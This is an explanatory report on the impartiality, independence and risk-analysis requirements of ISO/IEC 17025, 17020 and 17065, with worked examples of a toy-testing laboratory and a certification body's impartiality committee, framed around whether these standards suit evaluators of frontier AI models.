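# Impartiality requirements in ISO/IEC 17025, 17020 and 17065, and whether they fit AI evaluators

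## Accreditation, impartiality and independence

Conformity assessment shows whether a product, process, service or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, which do this by testing; ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which do it by examining; and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish all three standards jointly. A conformity assessment body that wants formal recognition applies to a national accreditation body, whose assessors check its technical competence and impartiality against the relevant standard. Impartiality matters because people cannot safely rely on a result from a skilled examiner who has a stake in it.

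The standards were developed around manufactured goods and industrial plant. A similar problem has since come up with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of the organisations that evaluate these models rely on donations, some rely on fees from the companies that build the models, and others belong to a developer or a government. How well the standards fit these evaluators depends on a few distinctions that accreditation specialists routinely make but most outsiders don't.

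### One pressure vessel, tested, inspected and certified

A failed weld on a steel air receiver, the tank that holds compressed air in a workshop, can kill anyone standing nearby. Buyers and regulators therefore want evidence that the welds are sound before anyone pressurises the tank.

The first piece comes from a laboratory, where a technician cuts a strip from a welded sample plate, pulls it in a machine until it breaks, and reports the stress at which it broke. This is testing, which the vocabulary standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The laboratory need not decide whether the result is good enough for this particular tank.

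An inspector does have to answer questions of that sort. She goes to the factory, compares the wall thickness and the welds with the drawings, watches the maker fill the tank with water and pump it above its working pressure, and decides whether the tank meets the requirements. Some requirements are exact, such as a minimum wall thickness, but for general ones, such as fitness for safe service, she has to use professional judgement, and there a bias could most easily affect her conclusion unnoticed. An early draft of the current inspection standard, reproduced in CEN's *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2026), named the use of professional judgement as an important difference between inspection and the neighbouring activities.

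Suppose the maker wants to sell five thousand of these tanks. A certification body reviews the test and inspection reports, decides whether the product meets the standard, and issues a certificate if it does. It may return later to check that production still meets the standard. ISO's public explainer *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. Test results often feed into an inspection, and a certification scheme (the rules for what the body assesses, against which requirements and by what method) can use inspection for the later checks.

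### The accreditation chain

A buyer of air receivers has no practical way to judge the laboratory that tested the steel. An accreditation body does that for her, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, NATA in Australia or DAkkS in Germany. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 definition, describes accreditation as a third-party attestation of a body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation "in performing specific conformity assessment activities". A laboratory accredited for tensile tests on steel is therefore not accredited for chemical analysis unless the assessors examined that too. The accreditation body assesses the laboratory and does not examine the air receiver itself.

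An accreditation body can get its authority from the state, but ISO/IEC also lists contracts, market acceptance and the owners of certification schemes as possible sources.

National accreditation bodies send evaluators to examine one another, and those that pass accept each other's accreditations. A report from an accredited laboratory in Adelaide can then satisfy a buyer in Singapore without a second test. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one such arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran another for certification bodies. The two merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over all their functions on 1 January 2026, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). IAF (2025) said in its launch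 statement that a single recognition arrangement would cover everything the two earlier ones had covered.

The arrangement has no legal force of its own. According to DAkkS, it leads to mutual recognition only where a state refers to it in law or a private scheme refers to it by contract, and in Germany the economics ministry decides whether to join. So the accreditation bodies at the top of the chain check one another, with no higher inspector, and each check depends on their willingness to find fault with a peer.

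### Impartiality and independence

ISO/IEC 17065:2012 defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity". According to a note to that definition, reproduced in *Impartiality* by the EU's railway agency (ERA), objectivity means that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved so that they do not adversely influence the body's activities. The second condition matters more in practice, because it allows a body to have a conflict of interest and still be impartial if it has resolved the conflict.

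Independence is a structural condition meant to support impartiality. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard defines it as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. For inspection bodies, the term also covers ties of ownership, management or activity, such as designing or selling the kind of item the body inspects. An assessor can establish much of a body's independence from share registers and organisation charts, but can judge its impartiality only from how people do the work.

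ISO's CASCO committee, which drafts the standards, took some time to separate independence from impartiality. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2005), a drafting guide numbered ISO/PAS 17001, treated independence as one of four components of impartiality. The 2012 certification standard listed it among terms that help to convey impartiality, and the 2020 vocabulary standard defined it separately. In the final draft of the 2026 inspection standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*, the committee dropped independence from the list of related terms and gave it its own clause. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) confirms that the published edition has the separate clause. The final draft's introduction explains that an inspection body's independence class reflects its level of independence, while the impartiality requirements apply equally to every class.

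It makes sense to separate independence from impartiality because an inspector can be independent and still biased. In an invented example, an inspector works for a firm that shares no owner, manager or product line with the tank maker she inspects. She has visited the same factory every month for nine years and likes the welding foreman. She has stopped asking for the X-ray images of the welds because he has never let her down. ISO's 2005 guide lists this threat as over-familiarity.

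The other inspector works for a refinery, in a department the refinery owns, and examines air receivers before his colleagues put them into service. He reports to the safety director and earns the same salary whether he passes or rejects a tank, and his rejections have stood even when they delayed a restart. His findings can be objective even though he is not independent of the refinery. Independence still matters, because his objectivity depends on the safety director continuing to back him, and the refinery can quickly change that arrangement.

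### First, second and third party

Assessments are also classified by the assessor's relationship to the object assessed. First-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the object, as when the tank maker's own laboratory breaks the strip. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a refinery examining a tank it is about to buy. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

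ISO/IEC's examples of first parties include investors in the object being assessed, as well as its designers and advertisers. Its examples of second parties include regulators who enforce product law to protect consumers, and consumer advocacy organisations, since they represent users. A government inspector is therefore not automatically a third party. A consultant who acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, regardless of whose name is on the report. ISO/IEC also warns readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract. An outside laboratory's work does not become first-party just because the supplier signed the contract, but it would if the supplier controlled the work.

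Laboratories and inspection bodies can seek accreditation as first, second or third parties. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), the next edition of ISO/IEC 17065, states in its scope that product certification is third-party by definition. ISO standards must leave first-, second- and third-party assessment all possible. A drafting guide that ANSI, the American standards institute, distributes calls this the neutrality principle. A requirement for third-party assessment of a particular product therefore has to come from a law, a buyer or a scheme.

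### Why the standards share wording

CASCO, which ISO set up in 1970, writes all three standards. In 2001 the ISO Council asked it to prepare common elements for its future documents, and a working group produced texts on impartiality, confidentiality, complaints and appeals, disclosure of information, and management systems. ISO/PAS 17001, from October 2005, covers impartiality. It is meant for people drafting standards, and laboratories and inspection bodies could not seek accreditation against it.

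ISO sorted the guide's contents by how much freedom drafters would have in using them. Working groups could substitute more specific terms in the obligatory sentences, but otherwise had to copy them unchanged or justify leaving them out. Under these sentences, the body is responsible for its own impartiality and must not give way to "commercial, financial or other pressures". It must continually identify risks to its impartiality and be able to show how it eliminates or minimises each one. Top management must be committed to impartiality, and everyone who could influence the work must act impartially.

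Recommended sentences were for groups that wanted more detail, and drafters could modify them. They include a ban on assessing an object for a customer after giving that customer design or consultancy services for it, a waiting period for staff who used to work for the customer (two years in the guide's examples), and a mechanism for balanced stakeholder involvement. The division between obligatory and recommended sentences explains much about how the three standards differ today. All three include the duty to look for risks because it was obligatory. The stakeholder mechanism was optional, and only the certification standard requires it.

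An internal CASCO document, PROC 33, replaced the 2005 guide and its four companions in 2014, according to *Revision of the common elements in CASCO standards*, a page from DIN, the German standards institute. CASCO is revising PROC 33, but new wording enters a standard only when that standard is next revised, so the three standards can differ slightly in phrasing. The 2005 text has "risks" to impartiality where the 2026 inspection standard has "threats". CASCO still keeps tight control of the shared text. When national members voted on the draft inspection standard in 2025, the secretariat told them in a note that the obligatory text, shaded in grey, was not open for comment.

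### Who pays

All three standards allow a client to pay the body that assesses it. The tank maker can pay the laboratory for the tensile test, the inspection body for the visit and the certification body for the certificate without the payments in themselves breaching any clause.

The common text treats money as one relationship among several. ISO's 2005 guide says that relationships based on finances, contracts, ownership or shared resources can threaten impartiality but do not necessarily do so. The final draft of the 2026 inspection standard says the same. The guide does count overdependence on fees and fear of losing the customer as threats once they are great enough to affect objectivity. It sets no numerical threshold, and none of the three standards caps the share of income a body may draw from one client. ISO/IEC 17020 is stricter about individuals and forbids paying inspection staff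 in a way that influences the results.

Letting the maker pay has a practical case. The maker needs the certificate to sell, and if buyers had to fund the testing, each could wait for another to do it. But a maker who pays usually also chooses the body, and can choose a more lenient one next year. The standards leave the body to manage that pressure as one of its own risks, and leave assessors to review how it does so.

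The table sets out what each standard adds to the common core. Practitioners call the record of risks and responses an impartiality risk analysis, although the standards do not use the term. In March 2026, ISO reduced the independence classes for inspection bodies from three to two (ISO, 2026). A new edition of ISO/IEC 17065 is also being prepared, and a public enquiry on the final draft ran from August to October 2026. The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *Konformitätsbewertung* (2026), still includes the mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, which is usually a committee.

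| Standard | Applies to | Ongoing risk analysis | Committee or similar mechanism | Independence class | Client may pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Laboratories | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | Inspection bodies | Yes | No | Yes, Type A or Type non-A | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 17065:2012 | Product certification bodies | Yes | Yes | No, all certification is third-party | Yes |

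## Testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025: finding and treating risks to impartiality

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a testing laboratory's impartiality depends mostly on how well it looks for its own conflicts of interest and what it does about them. The standard does not require the laboratory to meet an independence class or consult an impartiality committee. The impartiality rules are in clauses 4.1.1 to 4.1.5 of ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) and take up less than half a page.

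### The five clauses

Clause 4.1.1 requires a laboratory to do its work impartially and to structure and manage that work to safeguard impartiality. If an analyst's pay depends on the result and she still reports honestly, she has acted impartially, but the laboratory probably hasn't met the second requirement.

Clause 4.1.2 requires management to be committed to impartiality but doesn't explain how managers should show this commitment. Inspection bodies have a matching requirement and more guidance on it. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), known as P15, recommends a documented statement of commitment and adds that top management's actions should not contradict it. Checking those actions takes an assessor longer than checking the statement.

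Clause 4.1.3 repeats the common text on responsibility and outside pressure, so a laboratory can't excuse a softened report by saying the client insisted. Clause 7.1.4 applies the same idea to contracts. If a customer asks to change the agreed work, the change must not affect the laboratory's integrity or the validity of the results.

Clause 4.1.4 requires the laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis, including those that arise from its activities, its relationships and the relationships of its personnel. A note lists possible sources of threat, including commissions for bringing in new customers. Such relationships do not necessarily create a risk, so the laboratory has to judge each one.

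Clause 4.1.5 requires a laboratory to be able to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises each risk to impartiality it has found. The clause doesn't prescribe a particular document, but a laboratory with no record of its reasoning would have little evidence to offer.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018) classes the first three clauses as editorial changes from the 2005 edition and the last two as new. The 2005 edition dealt with conflicts of interest more narrowly. It required a laboratory inside an organisation that also did other work to define the responsibilities of key people who could influence the testing, so that potential conflicts could be identified. NIST, the US measurement institute, reproduces the 2005 wording in its *Internal Audit Checklist*, including a note that departments such as production or marketing should not adversely influence the laboratory's compliance.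 A stand-alone laboratory had no explicit duty to look for risks.

CASCO also removed a note from the 2005 edition that laboratories wanting recognition as third parties should avoid activities that might endanger trust in their independence of judgement. In the 2017 edition, the committee struck "independence" from the terms listed under the definition of impartiality, nine years before it did the same in the inspection standard. ANSI, in an article on the transition, calls the new impartiality requirements clearer. That is fair about the duty to look for risks, but the 2017 text gives laboratories less guidance than before on which activities to avoid.

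The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 does not appear to be under revision. ISO confirmed it in August 2023, and the committee has recently worked on other standards. The Japanese Standards Association's July briefing, *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), describes revisions of the standards for inspection, product certification and certification of persons, but mentions none for laboratories. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards* names the same three. ILAC's working group on ISO/IEC 17025 met in Bangkok in October 2025, and its detailed discussion was about sampling, according to ILAC's *AIC Update*. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so its members should vote again around 2028 on whether to keep, revise or withdraw ISO/IEC 17025.

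### What "on an ongoing basis" means

The same phrase appears in the inspection standard, where ILAC interprets it to mean that an inspection body identifies risks whenever something happens that might bear on its impartiality, rather than on a fixed schedule. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, later explained what counts as such an event. Its *Question 28.2 Type A independence* (2014) gives a change of personnel or owner, a merger and a takeover as examples, and advises inspection bodies to define such events in their risk analysis. It also says that analysing the risks once a year, at the management review, is "not automatically sufficient". Neither text binds a laboratory, but it would be odd to read the same wording differently in the two standards.

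European Accreditation also recommends doing the risk analysis before the event. Suppose a paint company is about to buy a laboratory that tests its competitors' paints. If the laboratory analyses the risk before the sale, it can still ask for terms that keep the new owner's sales staff from seeing the test results, whereas six months after the sale it can only record who has already seen them.

Management won't learn of some events unless staff report them. An analyst may be the only person at the laboratory who knows that her brother has taken a job with a customer, for example. Staff therefore need a way to report such events when they happen. ILAC advises inspection bodies to let everyone who works for them record issues as they arise, and notes that threats and inducements can come from inside or outside the body at any time.

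A yearly review is still useful because it can catch slow changes, such as a client's share of revenue rising from 20% to 45% over five years without any event to trigger a review. ILAC recommends putting both the process for finding risks and its conclusions on the agenda of the annual management review.

### A four-column format, and two kinds of threat

Annex 1 of ILAC P15 gives inspection bodies a possible format for their impartiality risk analysis. It is a table with four columns: the situation, the risk it creates, the control measure and its monitoring, and where the body has embedded the control in its management system, such as in a procedure, instruction, form or statement. The rows fall under three headings, which are the body's activities, its relationships and the relationships of its personnel. These headings match clause 4.1.4 of the laboratory standard, so a laboratory can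 use the format unchanged.

The fourth column is useful because a control known only to one manager may stop working when she goes on holiday, while a restriction in the scheduling software stays in place.

A laboratory has to classify a threat before choosing a control. European Accreditation separates threats that a body can eliminate from those it needs to manage. If a problem cannot be fixed, it is a nonconformity, and the body has to change its arrangements. The body still needs to review eliminated threats regularly in case they return, and managed threats more often, at intervals that fit the level of risk.

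ISO/IEC 17025 lets the laboratory decide how to treat each risk. The inspection standard is stricter with Type A bodies, which must end certain ties and cannot manage them with controls. A laboratory can reasonably judge a proposed control by whether it still relies on the person with the conflict. If the head of a production line also tests its output, a second signature still leaves her judging her own work, so the laboratory should take one of the jobs away from her. If the risk comes from a large client, the laboratory may be unable to replace the income, but it can keep the client's account manager away from the people doing the tests.

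### A toy laboratory with three conflicts

A hypothetical toy-testing laboratory earns €2 million a year. One toy company, Client A, pays €900,000 of that, or 45%. One of the five analysts is married to Client A's quality manager. The laboratory also pays each analyst a €300 bonus in any month when at least 95% of her reports go out within five working days.

The bonus can give an analyst a reason to pass a toy, even though it rewards speed and doesn't mention passes. When a toy fails, the laboratory repeats the test, which takes two more days and makes the report late. An analyst with 40 reports in a month can be late with two and keep her bonus. Of the 2,200 toys the laboratory tests each year, 124 (5.6%) fail, so she can expect a little over two failures a month. By chance alone, she will have three or more in about four months out of ten. In those months the third failure costs her €300,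 and she may well know this when she looks at a lead reading just above the limit.

A filled-in analysis might look like this:

| Situation | Impartiality risk | Control measure and its monitoring | Where the control is embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities: monthly bonus for prompt reports | A failure delays the report, so analysts lose money by finding failures | Payroll leaves repeat tests out of the count of late reports; the laboratory's quality manager checks the count monthly | Bonus rules, payroll form |
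| Relationships of the laboratory: Client A pays 45% of revenue | Staff pass doubtful toys to keep the client | Reception replaces client names with codes; only a technical reviewer can change a result; a second laboratory retests 40 of Client A's passed toys each year without seeing the first results | Sample procedure, software permissions, contract with the second laboratory |
| Relationships of personnel: an analyst's husband is Client A's quality manager | She favours his company's toys or tells him results early | The software blocks her from Client A's jobs and records; the laboratory's quality manager checks the access log monthly | Personnel file, software permissions |
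| All of the above | Any of the above | Everyone signs an impartiality statement each January | Signed statements |

The signed statement reminds staff what the laboratory expects and may prompt someone to disclose a conflict. But when a reading is doubtful, the statement has no effect on who tests the toy, what she knows about it or what she earns from it. ILAC similarly warns inspection bodies that policies can communicate expectations of integrity, but their existence may not show that integrity is present.

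The software block stops the system from assigning Client A's toys to the analyst, and the access log would record any exception. This nearly eliminates the risk in the tests themselves, although she could still talk to colleagues over lunch. The block is most vulnerable in August, when two other analysts are on leave and someone may suggest lifting it for a week. The risk also depends on how soon the laboratory acts after the analyst marries. Client A, her husband's company, sends 1,000 toys a year. If the five analysts share them equally, and the couple married in March but the laboratory waited for its December review, she would have tested about 150 of them in the meantime.

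Sample codes hide the client's identity well for a jar of paint, but an analyst will recognise a famous doll whatever the label says. Almost half the toys in the laboratory come from Client A, so an analyst could also guess the source of a less familiar toy.

Leaving repeat tests out of the bonus count removes the €300 penalty, as long as payroll applies the rule correctly. Dropping the bonus would be simpler and would eliminate the threat. But ISO/IEC 17025 has no rule on how to pay staff like the one in ISO/IEC 17020, so the laboratory may keep the bonus if it can show that it controls the risk.

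Client A's 45% share is the hardest of the three risks. The director stands to lose €900,000 if Client A leaves, and also employs the technical reviewer. The laboratory can manage this threat but not remove it, so it needs a way to notice if its controls are failing. It could compare the failure rate of Client A's toys with that of other clients' toys. Suppose 40 of Client A's 1,000 toys fail in a year (4%), against 84 of the other clients' 1,200 (7%). A gap that size over a year would rarely arise by chance. Over a single quarter, the same rates would mean about 10 failures in 250 against 21 in 300, and that gap could easily be chance, so a quarterly comparison would be of little use.

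Even the yearly gap could arise because Client A makes better toys. The retest helps check this, because good toys should also pass at the second laboratory. If staff had wrongly passed 30 toys, enough to lower the failure rate from 7% to 4%, a random sample of 40 from the 960 passes would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of them. Choosing toys with readings close to the limit would increase that chance. At €900 a test, the retests cost €36,000 a year, and they are the only control in the table that could directly expose a softened result.

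Clause 4.1 doesn't limit how much of its income a laboratory can earn from one client, so the requirements would be the same even if that share were 95%. A low ceiling would exclude many laboratories inside manufacturing companies, whose only customer is their owner. It would also soon affect AI evaluators, since only a handful of developers could hire them. ISO/IEC 17025 would allow evaluators to rely on so few clients, but they would have to explain how they control the risk to their impartiality.

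### ACCREDIA's criteria

Different assessors can easily reach different answers under a rule this open. Italy's national accreditation body tried to reduce the variation by adopting harmonised criteria on 27 September 2022. ACCREDIA (2022), which sets out these criteria, describes 40 situations in testing and calibration laboratories. For each, it lists what assessors should examine and gives a ruling on whether the situation is admissible. Some of the rulings are stricter for work under the EU's Construction Products Regulation.

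| Situation | General ruling | Construction products |
|---|---|---|
| Some customers supply a significant share of revenue | Admissible with a risk analysis | No separate ruling |
| Companies that own the laboratory are also potential clients | Admissible with a risk assessment of the ownership | No separate ruling |
| The sample belongs to the person testing it, or to an acquaintance | Admissible if staff don't know whose it is, where possible | Not admissible |
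| A manufacturer's laboratory tests only for its own company | Admissible with a risk assessment | Not admissible |
| The laboratory has a new corporate structure and has not updated its analysis | Not admissible | Not admissible |

ACCREDIA gives no percentage for a dominant client. Assessors look at the laboratory's procedures and how it manages its customers, including timelines, presumably to see whether the dominant client is served out of turn. The toy laboratory would probably pass. A laboratory whose main client owns a large part of it could also pass, provided it has assessed that risk.

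Several of the outright refusals concern work the laboratory has not done, such as making a formal management commitment to impartiality or considering the risks in taking samples. ACCREDIA also rejects the argument that a laboratory needs no risk analysis because it only does testing. Such a laboratory may conclude that its risk is minimal or absent, but only after doing the analysis. A laboratory that has been through a merger must update its analysis even if its employees are the same.

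The criteria give less guidance on how good the risk analysis has to be. Many rulings amount to "admissible, provided it is managed with a risk analysis", which gives careful and careless laboratories much the same instruction. The rulings are more useful where they name a control, such as anonymous samples, supervision or automated data entry. None of the 40 situations deals with bonuses. The closest to the married analyst's case is a sample owned by an acquaintance, which has to be anonymous only "where possible". Anonymity often isn't possible for a famous doll, and the general ruling then requires little more than considering the problem in the risk assessment.

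### Laboratories owned by manufacturers

Because ISO/IEC 17025 has no independence classes, a manufacturer's own laboratory can apply for accreditation on the same terms as a commercial one. An ISO brochure says the standard is for all kinds of laboratories, including those owned and operated by government or industry. Clause 5.1 allows a laboratory to be a defined part of a larger legal entity, and clause 5.5 requires it to set out its place in any parent organisation. The drafters clearly had in-house laboratories in mind, since a note allows simpler contract reviews for "internal" customers.

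Anton Paar, an Austrian instrument maker, is a current example of a company that calibrates the kinds of instruments it sells. Its laboratory in Graz is accredited to calibrate density meters and thermometers, and the company added selected viscometers and rheometers in November 2026, according to AZoM's *Anton Paar Expands Accredited ISO 17025 Calibration Services* (2026). Under the Italian criteria, a calibration laboratory whose owner makes or repairs the same devices is admissible if functionally independent staff do the calibrations, the laboratory checks its data from acquisition to certificate, and its risk analysis includes the threat to impartiality.

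A manufacturer with its own laboratory can test every batch without waiting for an outside firm, and its staff know the product. But someone with a delivery deadline may have power over the person doing the test. ACCREDIA deals with this risk mainly with rules about the organisation chart. It refuses a company laboratory if the laboratory manager reports to the head of production or to the department that delivers the samples. It also refuses one if the manager or the person doing the test has a job in the department that makes the samples. It is more lenient about calibration, and objects only if the same person is head of production control for the instrument, calibrates it and issues the certificate.

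An in-house laboratory that sells testing to outside companies has a further conflict of interest, because some of those customers may compete with its owner. Assessors then look at how it handles outside samples, for example whether it anonymizes them.

Separate reporting lines keep the production manager from giving the analyst orders, but both lines usually end with the same chief executive, who wants the product to ship. Accreditation shows that an outside body has accepted how the laboratory manages this conflict, but it doesn't make the laboratory a third party. A buyer who needs a third party has to check who owns the laboratory. For construction products, the Italian criteria exclude all in-house laboratories, even those with separate reporting lines.

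## Certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17065: prohibitions and the impartiality committee

ISO/IEC 17065 bans some conflicts of interest outright. For example, a certification body can't certify products it makes, whereas an accredited in-house laboratory can test its owner's products. The body must manage its other conflicts itself, as laboratories do under ISO/IEC 17025, but it must also let a balanced group of interested parties comment on how it manages them.

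Certification has the strictest rules because of who relies on the result. A laboratory's customer can ask the technician how she cut the strip, but a garage owner who sees a certification mark on an air receiver has probably never heard of the laboratory. If the certification body had also designed the receiver, the owner would have only the designer's word that it was safe. ISO/IEC counts consumers and other members of the public among the parties with an interest in certification, and says its value comes from the trust created when an impartial and competent third party demonstrates that requirements have been met.

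### Bans that no control can lift

Clause 4.2 includes the common duties to resist pressure and to find and treat risks. Clause 4.2.6 adds prohibitions, which the US accreditation body IAS lists in its *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021). A certification body must not design, make, install, distribute or maintain a product it certifies, and similar bans cover processes and services. It must not offer consultancy to its clients. If a scheme requires it to evaluate a client's management system, it must not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits. A certification body that makes the tanks it certifies can't justify this by showing that it controls the risk, as a toy laboratory could to keep its staff bonus.

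The standard defines consultancy more narrowly than everyday usage does, as participation in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. A certification body can still explain its findings and clarify requirements, according to a note in the *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) from IECEx, the IEC's certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. Suppose a reviewer rejects a tank because a weld near the drain is too thin. She can tell the maker which requirement the weld fails and by how much. If she sketches a new joint, she is taking part in the design and may later have to judge her own sketch. It is less clear whether she can mention that other makers use thicker plate there, since that goes beyond explaining the finding but is hard to call participation in design.

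The rules on testing are looser. Clause 6.2.2.2 lets a certification body use a laboratory that isn't independent, such as the client's own, if the certification body manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. The tank maker's technician can therefore break the strip. The rules are strictest at the end, when the certification body reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant the certificate. Clause 7.6.2 reserves that decision for people who took no part in the evaluation.

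Clients can still pay for all of this, but clause 4.6 requires the body to explain on request how it is funded and give general information about its fees.

### Related companies and former consultants

The bans in clause 4.2.6 cover every part of the same legal entity and any company under the certification body's organisational control. They don't cover a parent company that is a separate legal entity, because the certification body doesn't control it, but clause 4.2.7 requires the certification body to ensure that the parent's activities don't compromise its impartiality. If the parent makes the certified product or provides consultancy, clause 4.2.8 also bars the certification body's managers, reviewers and decision-makers from taking part in the parent's activities. The parent's staff, in turn, can't manage the certification body, review its files or decide on certificates.

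A tank maker shouldn't be able to set up a subsidiary to certify its tanks, because a certification body is defined as a third party and a subsidiary is hardly independent of its owner. Clause 4.2.8, read alone, seems to allow it. The clause's barrier makes more sense when the tie is looser, such as when one holding company owns both a certification body and a small design consultancy. But the holding company itself neither makes tanks nor advises on them, so the barrier wouldn't stop it from replacing a certification manager whose refusals annoy the consultancy's customers. The certification body would have to address that risk under the general clauses.

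Clause 4.2.9, on marketing, prohibits a certification body from suggesting that a client will be certified faster or more cheaply by hiring a particular consultancy.

Clause 4.2.10 sets a cooling-off period for individuals. Someone who has provided consultancy for a product can't review it or decide on its certificate until a period specified by the certification body has passed. According to a note that IECEx reproduces, this period is often two years, and the scheme can set it instead of the body. With a two-year period, an engineer who helped design a tank in March 2025 couldn't review it until March 2027. Read literally, the rule applies to the product and not the client, so she could review the same maker's next model in April 2025. Other clauses should cover this gap. Clause 6.1.3 requires people involved in certification to sign a commitment to declare their own and their employer's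 past and present ties to suppliers, and the body has to use these declarations when it looks for risks to impartiality.

### What the committee reviews

Clause 5.2 requires a "mechanism for safeguarding impartiality". This is usually a committee, and a note allows several certification bodies to share one. The mechanism gives input on three subjects, and A2LA, another US accreditation body, illustrated each in March 2026.

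The mechanism comments on the certification body's impartiality policies and principles, and may suggest changes to them. It also looks for any tendency to let commercial or other considerations interfere with impartial certification. A2LA gives the example of a fee that clients can pay for a faster decision, which the mechanism might find isn't structured to safeguard impartiality. The mechanism also advises on anything that affects confidence in certification, including openness. A2LA's hypothetical example is a laboratory that the certification body uses and that has issued fraudulent test reports.

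Clause 5.2.2 gives the mechanism access to all the information it needs for its functions, and clause 4.2.4 requires the certification body to make available its evidence of how it eliminates or minimises each risk it has identified. Members can therefore ask for the impartiality risk analysis, and could also reasonably ask how many decisions the body made under the faster service and how many were refusals. But clause 5.2.2 doesn't specify who settles a dispute over whether information is necessary, and members may not know what to ask about a risk the body left out of its analysis.

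### Who can be a member

The certification body must identify and invite the parties with a significant interest in its work. According to a note to clause 5.2.4, these may include clients, their customers, manufacturers, suppliers, users, conformity assessment experts, trade associations, regulators and consumer organisations. Not every interest can be represented on the committee, and one representative of each may be enough. Clause 5.2.2 requires balanced representation so that no single interest predominates.

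The certification body's personnel, internal or external, count as one interest. This is sensible because they all depend on the body for work, and the committee has to judge whether the body gives way to commercial pressure. If its technical director, its sales manager and a freelance reviewer counted as three interests, the body could fill the committee with people it pays.

European Accreditation has answered several questions about membership that the standard leaves open. *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022) addresses whether a single person could be the whole mechanism. The reply calls this "quite unlikely", but its reasoning almost rules it out. Even a person with authority to speak for several important parties may not do so, because the mechanism needs balanced representation.

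According to European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022), a certification body's staff can be full, voting members of its impartiality committee as long as they count as one interest and don't predominate. More than one of them, including top managers, may also attend as observers. Observers don't vote, but a client's representative may be less willing to criticise a managing director who is in the room.

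Members of the impartiality committee don't have to prove any competence unless they take part in certification itself, according to European Accreditation's *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality* (2025). A 2013 IAF document had told accreditation bodies to check that management system certifiers set competence criteria for their committee members. European Accreditation now says the enforceable requirement is that a certification body show it effectively identifies and consults the right parties. This makes it easier to recruit a consumer representative who can't read an X-ray of a weld but can ask why one client gets all its certificates in a week. It also means a committee could fail to notice that a technical explanation is misleading.

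Clients can sit on the impartiality committee but not on a committee that decides on certificates. European Accreditation answered in *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) that only the impartiality mechanism needs balanced interests, and that a client who helped to decide on certificates would have a direct conflict of interest. A note to clause 5.2.1 lets the mechanism take on other tasks, including decisions, if they don't compromise its main role, but under this answer a mechanism with clients among its members would have to leave the decisions to someone else.

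### A committee that only looks balanced

Suppose a body that certifies air receivers appoints seven people to its impartiality committee. Each member is listed under a different label, but some of them have the same kind of ties.

| Label on the list | Member | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Quality manager at a tank maker | Tank makers |
| Trade association | Secretary of an association that tank makers fund | Tank makers |
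| Academic | Metallurgist whose post the association funds | Tank makers |
| Customer of clients | Buyer at a wholesaler that a tank maker owns | Tank makers |
| Conformity assessment expert | Retired engineer who reviews files for the certification body on contract | Certification body |
| Certification body | Its technical director | Certification body |
| Regulator | Workplace safety official | Public safety |

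Tank makers have four of the seven votes, so a single interest predominates and the committee doesn't meet clause 5.2.2. An assessor who saw only the labels could easily miss this. The duty to declare ties to suppliers applies to people involved in the certification process and may not cover someone who only advises on impartiality, so the certification body would be wise to ask its committee members for the same declarations.

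If the safety official proposes ending the fee for faster decisions, she loses by six votes to one, because the tank makers like the speed and the certification body likes the income.

A2LA accepts weighted input to restore balance. In its example, two staff members each count for half as much as the scheme owner, so the certification body and the scheme owner have equal influence. The same method would give each tank-maker member a quarter of a vote, each of the certification body's two people half a vote, and the official a full vote. No interest would then predominate, but the official would still lose by two votes to one. Clause 5.2.2 only guards against a single dominant interest, so it doesn't stop two interests that want the same thing from outvoting a third.

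Changing the committee's members would help more than changing their voting weights. The body could keep the tank maker, its technical director and the official, and replace the other four with a wholesaler that no tank maker owns, a garage workers' union, an insurer that pays when tanks burst and a metallurgist without industry funding. The official could still lose the vote, but the voters would include people whom a bad tank could injure or cost money.

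### When management ignores the advice

The certification body chooses whom to invite onto the committee, and those members can only advise. Its managers could therefore pick agreeable people and ignore their advice.

Under clause 5.2.3, if top management doesn't follow the mechanism's input, the mechanism has the right to take independent action, for example by informing authorities, the accreditation body or other stakeholders. This is a serious threat to a business that needs its accreditation. A committee may never have to use this right, because managers who know that members can go to the accreditation body have a reason to settle the matter first.

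But the right belongs to the mechanism as a whole. In the air receiver example, the majority rejected the official's proposal, so it never became committee input that management could ignore. She could still complain to the accreditation body, but clause 5.2.3 would give her no special standing. A certification body that controls the balance of the committee therefore has some control over whether the committee takes a matter outside the certification body.

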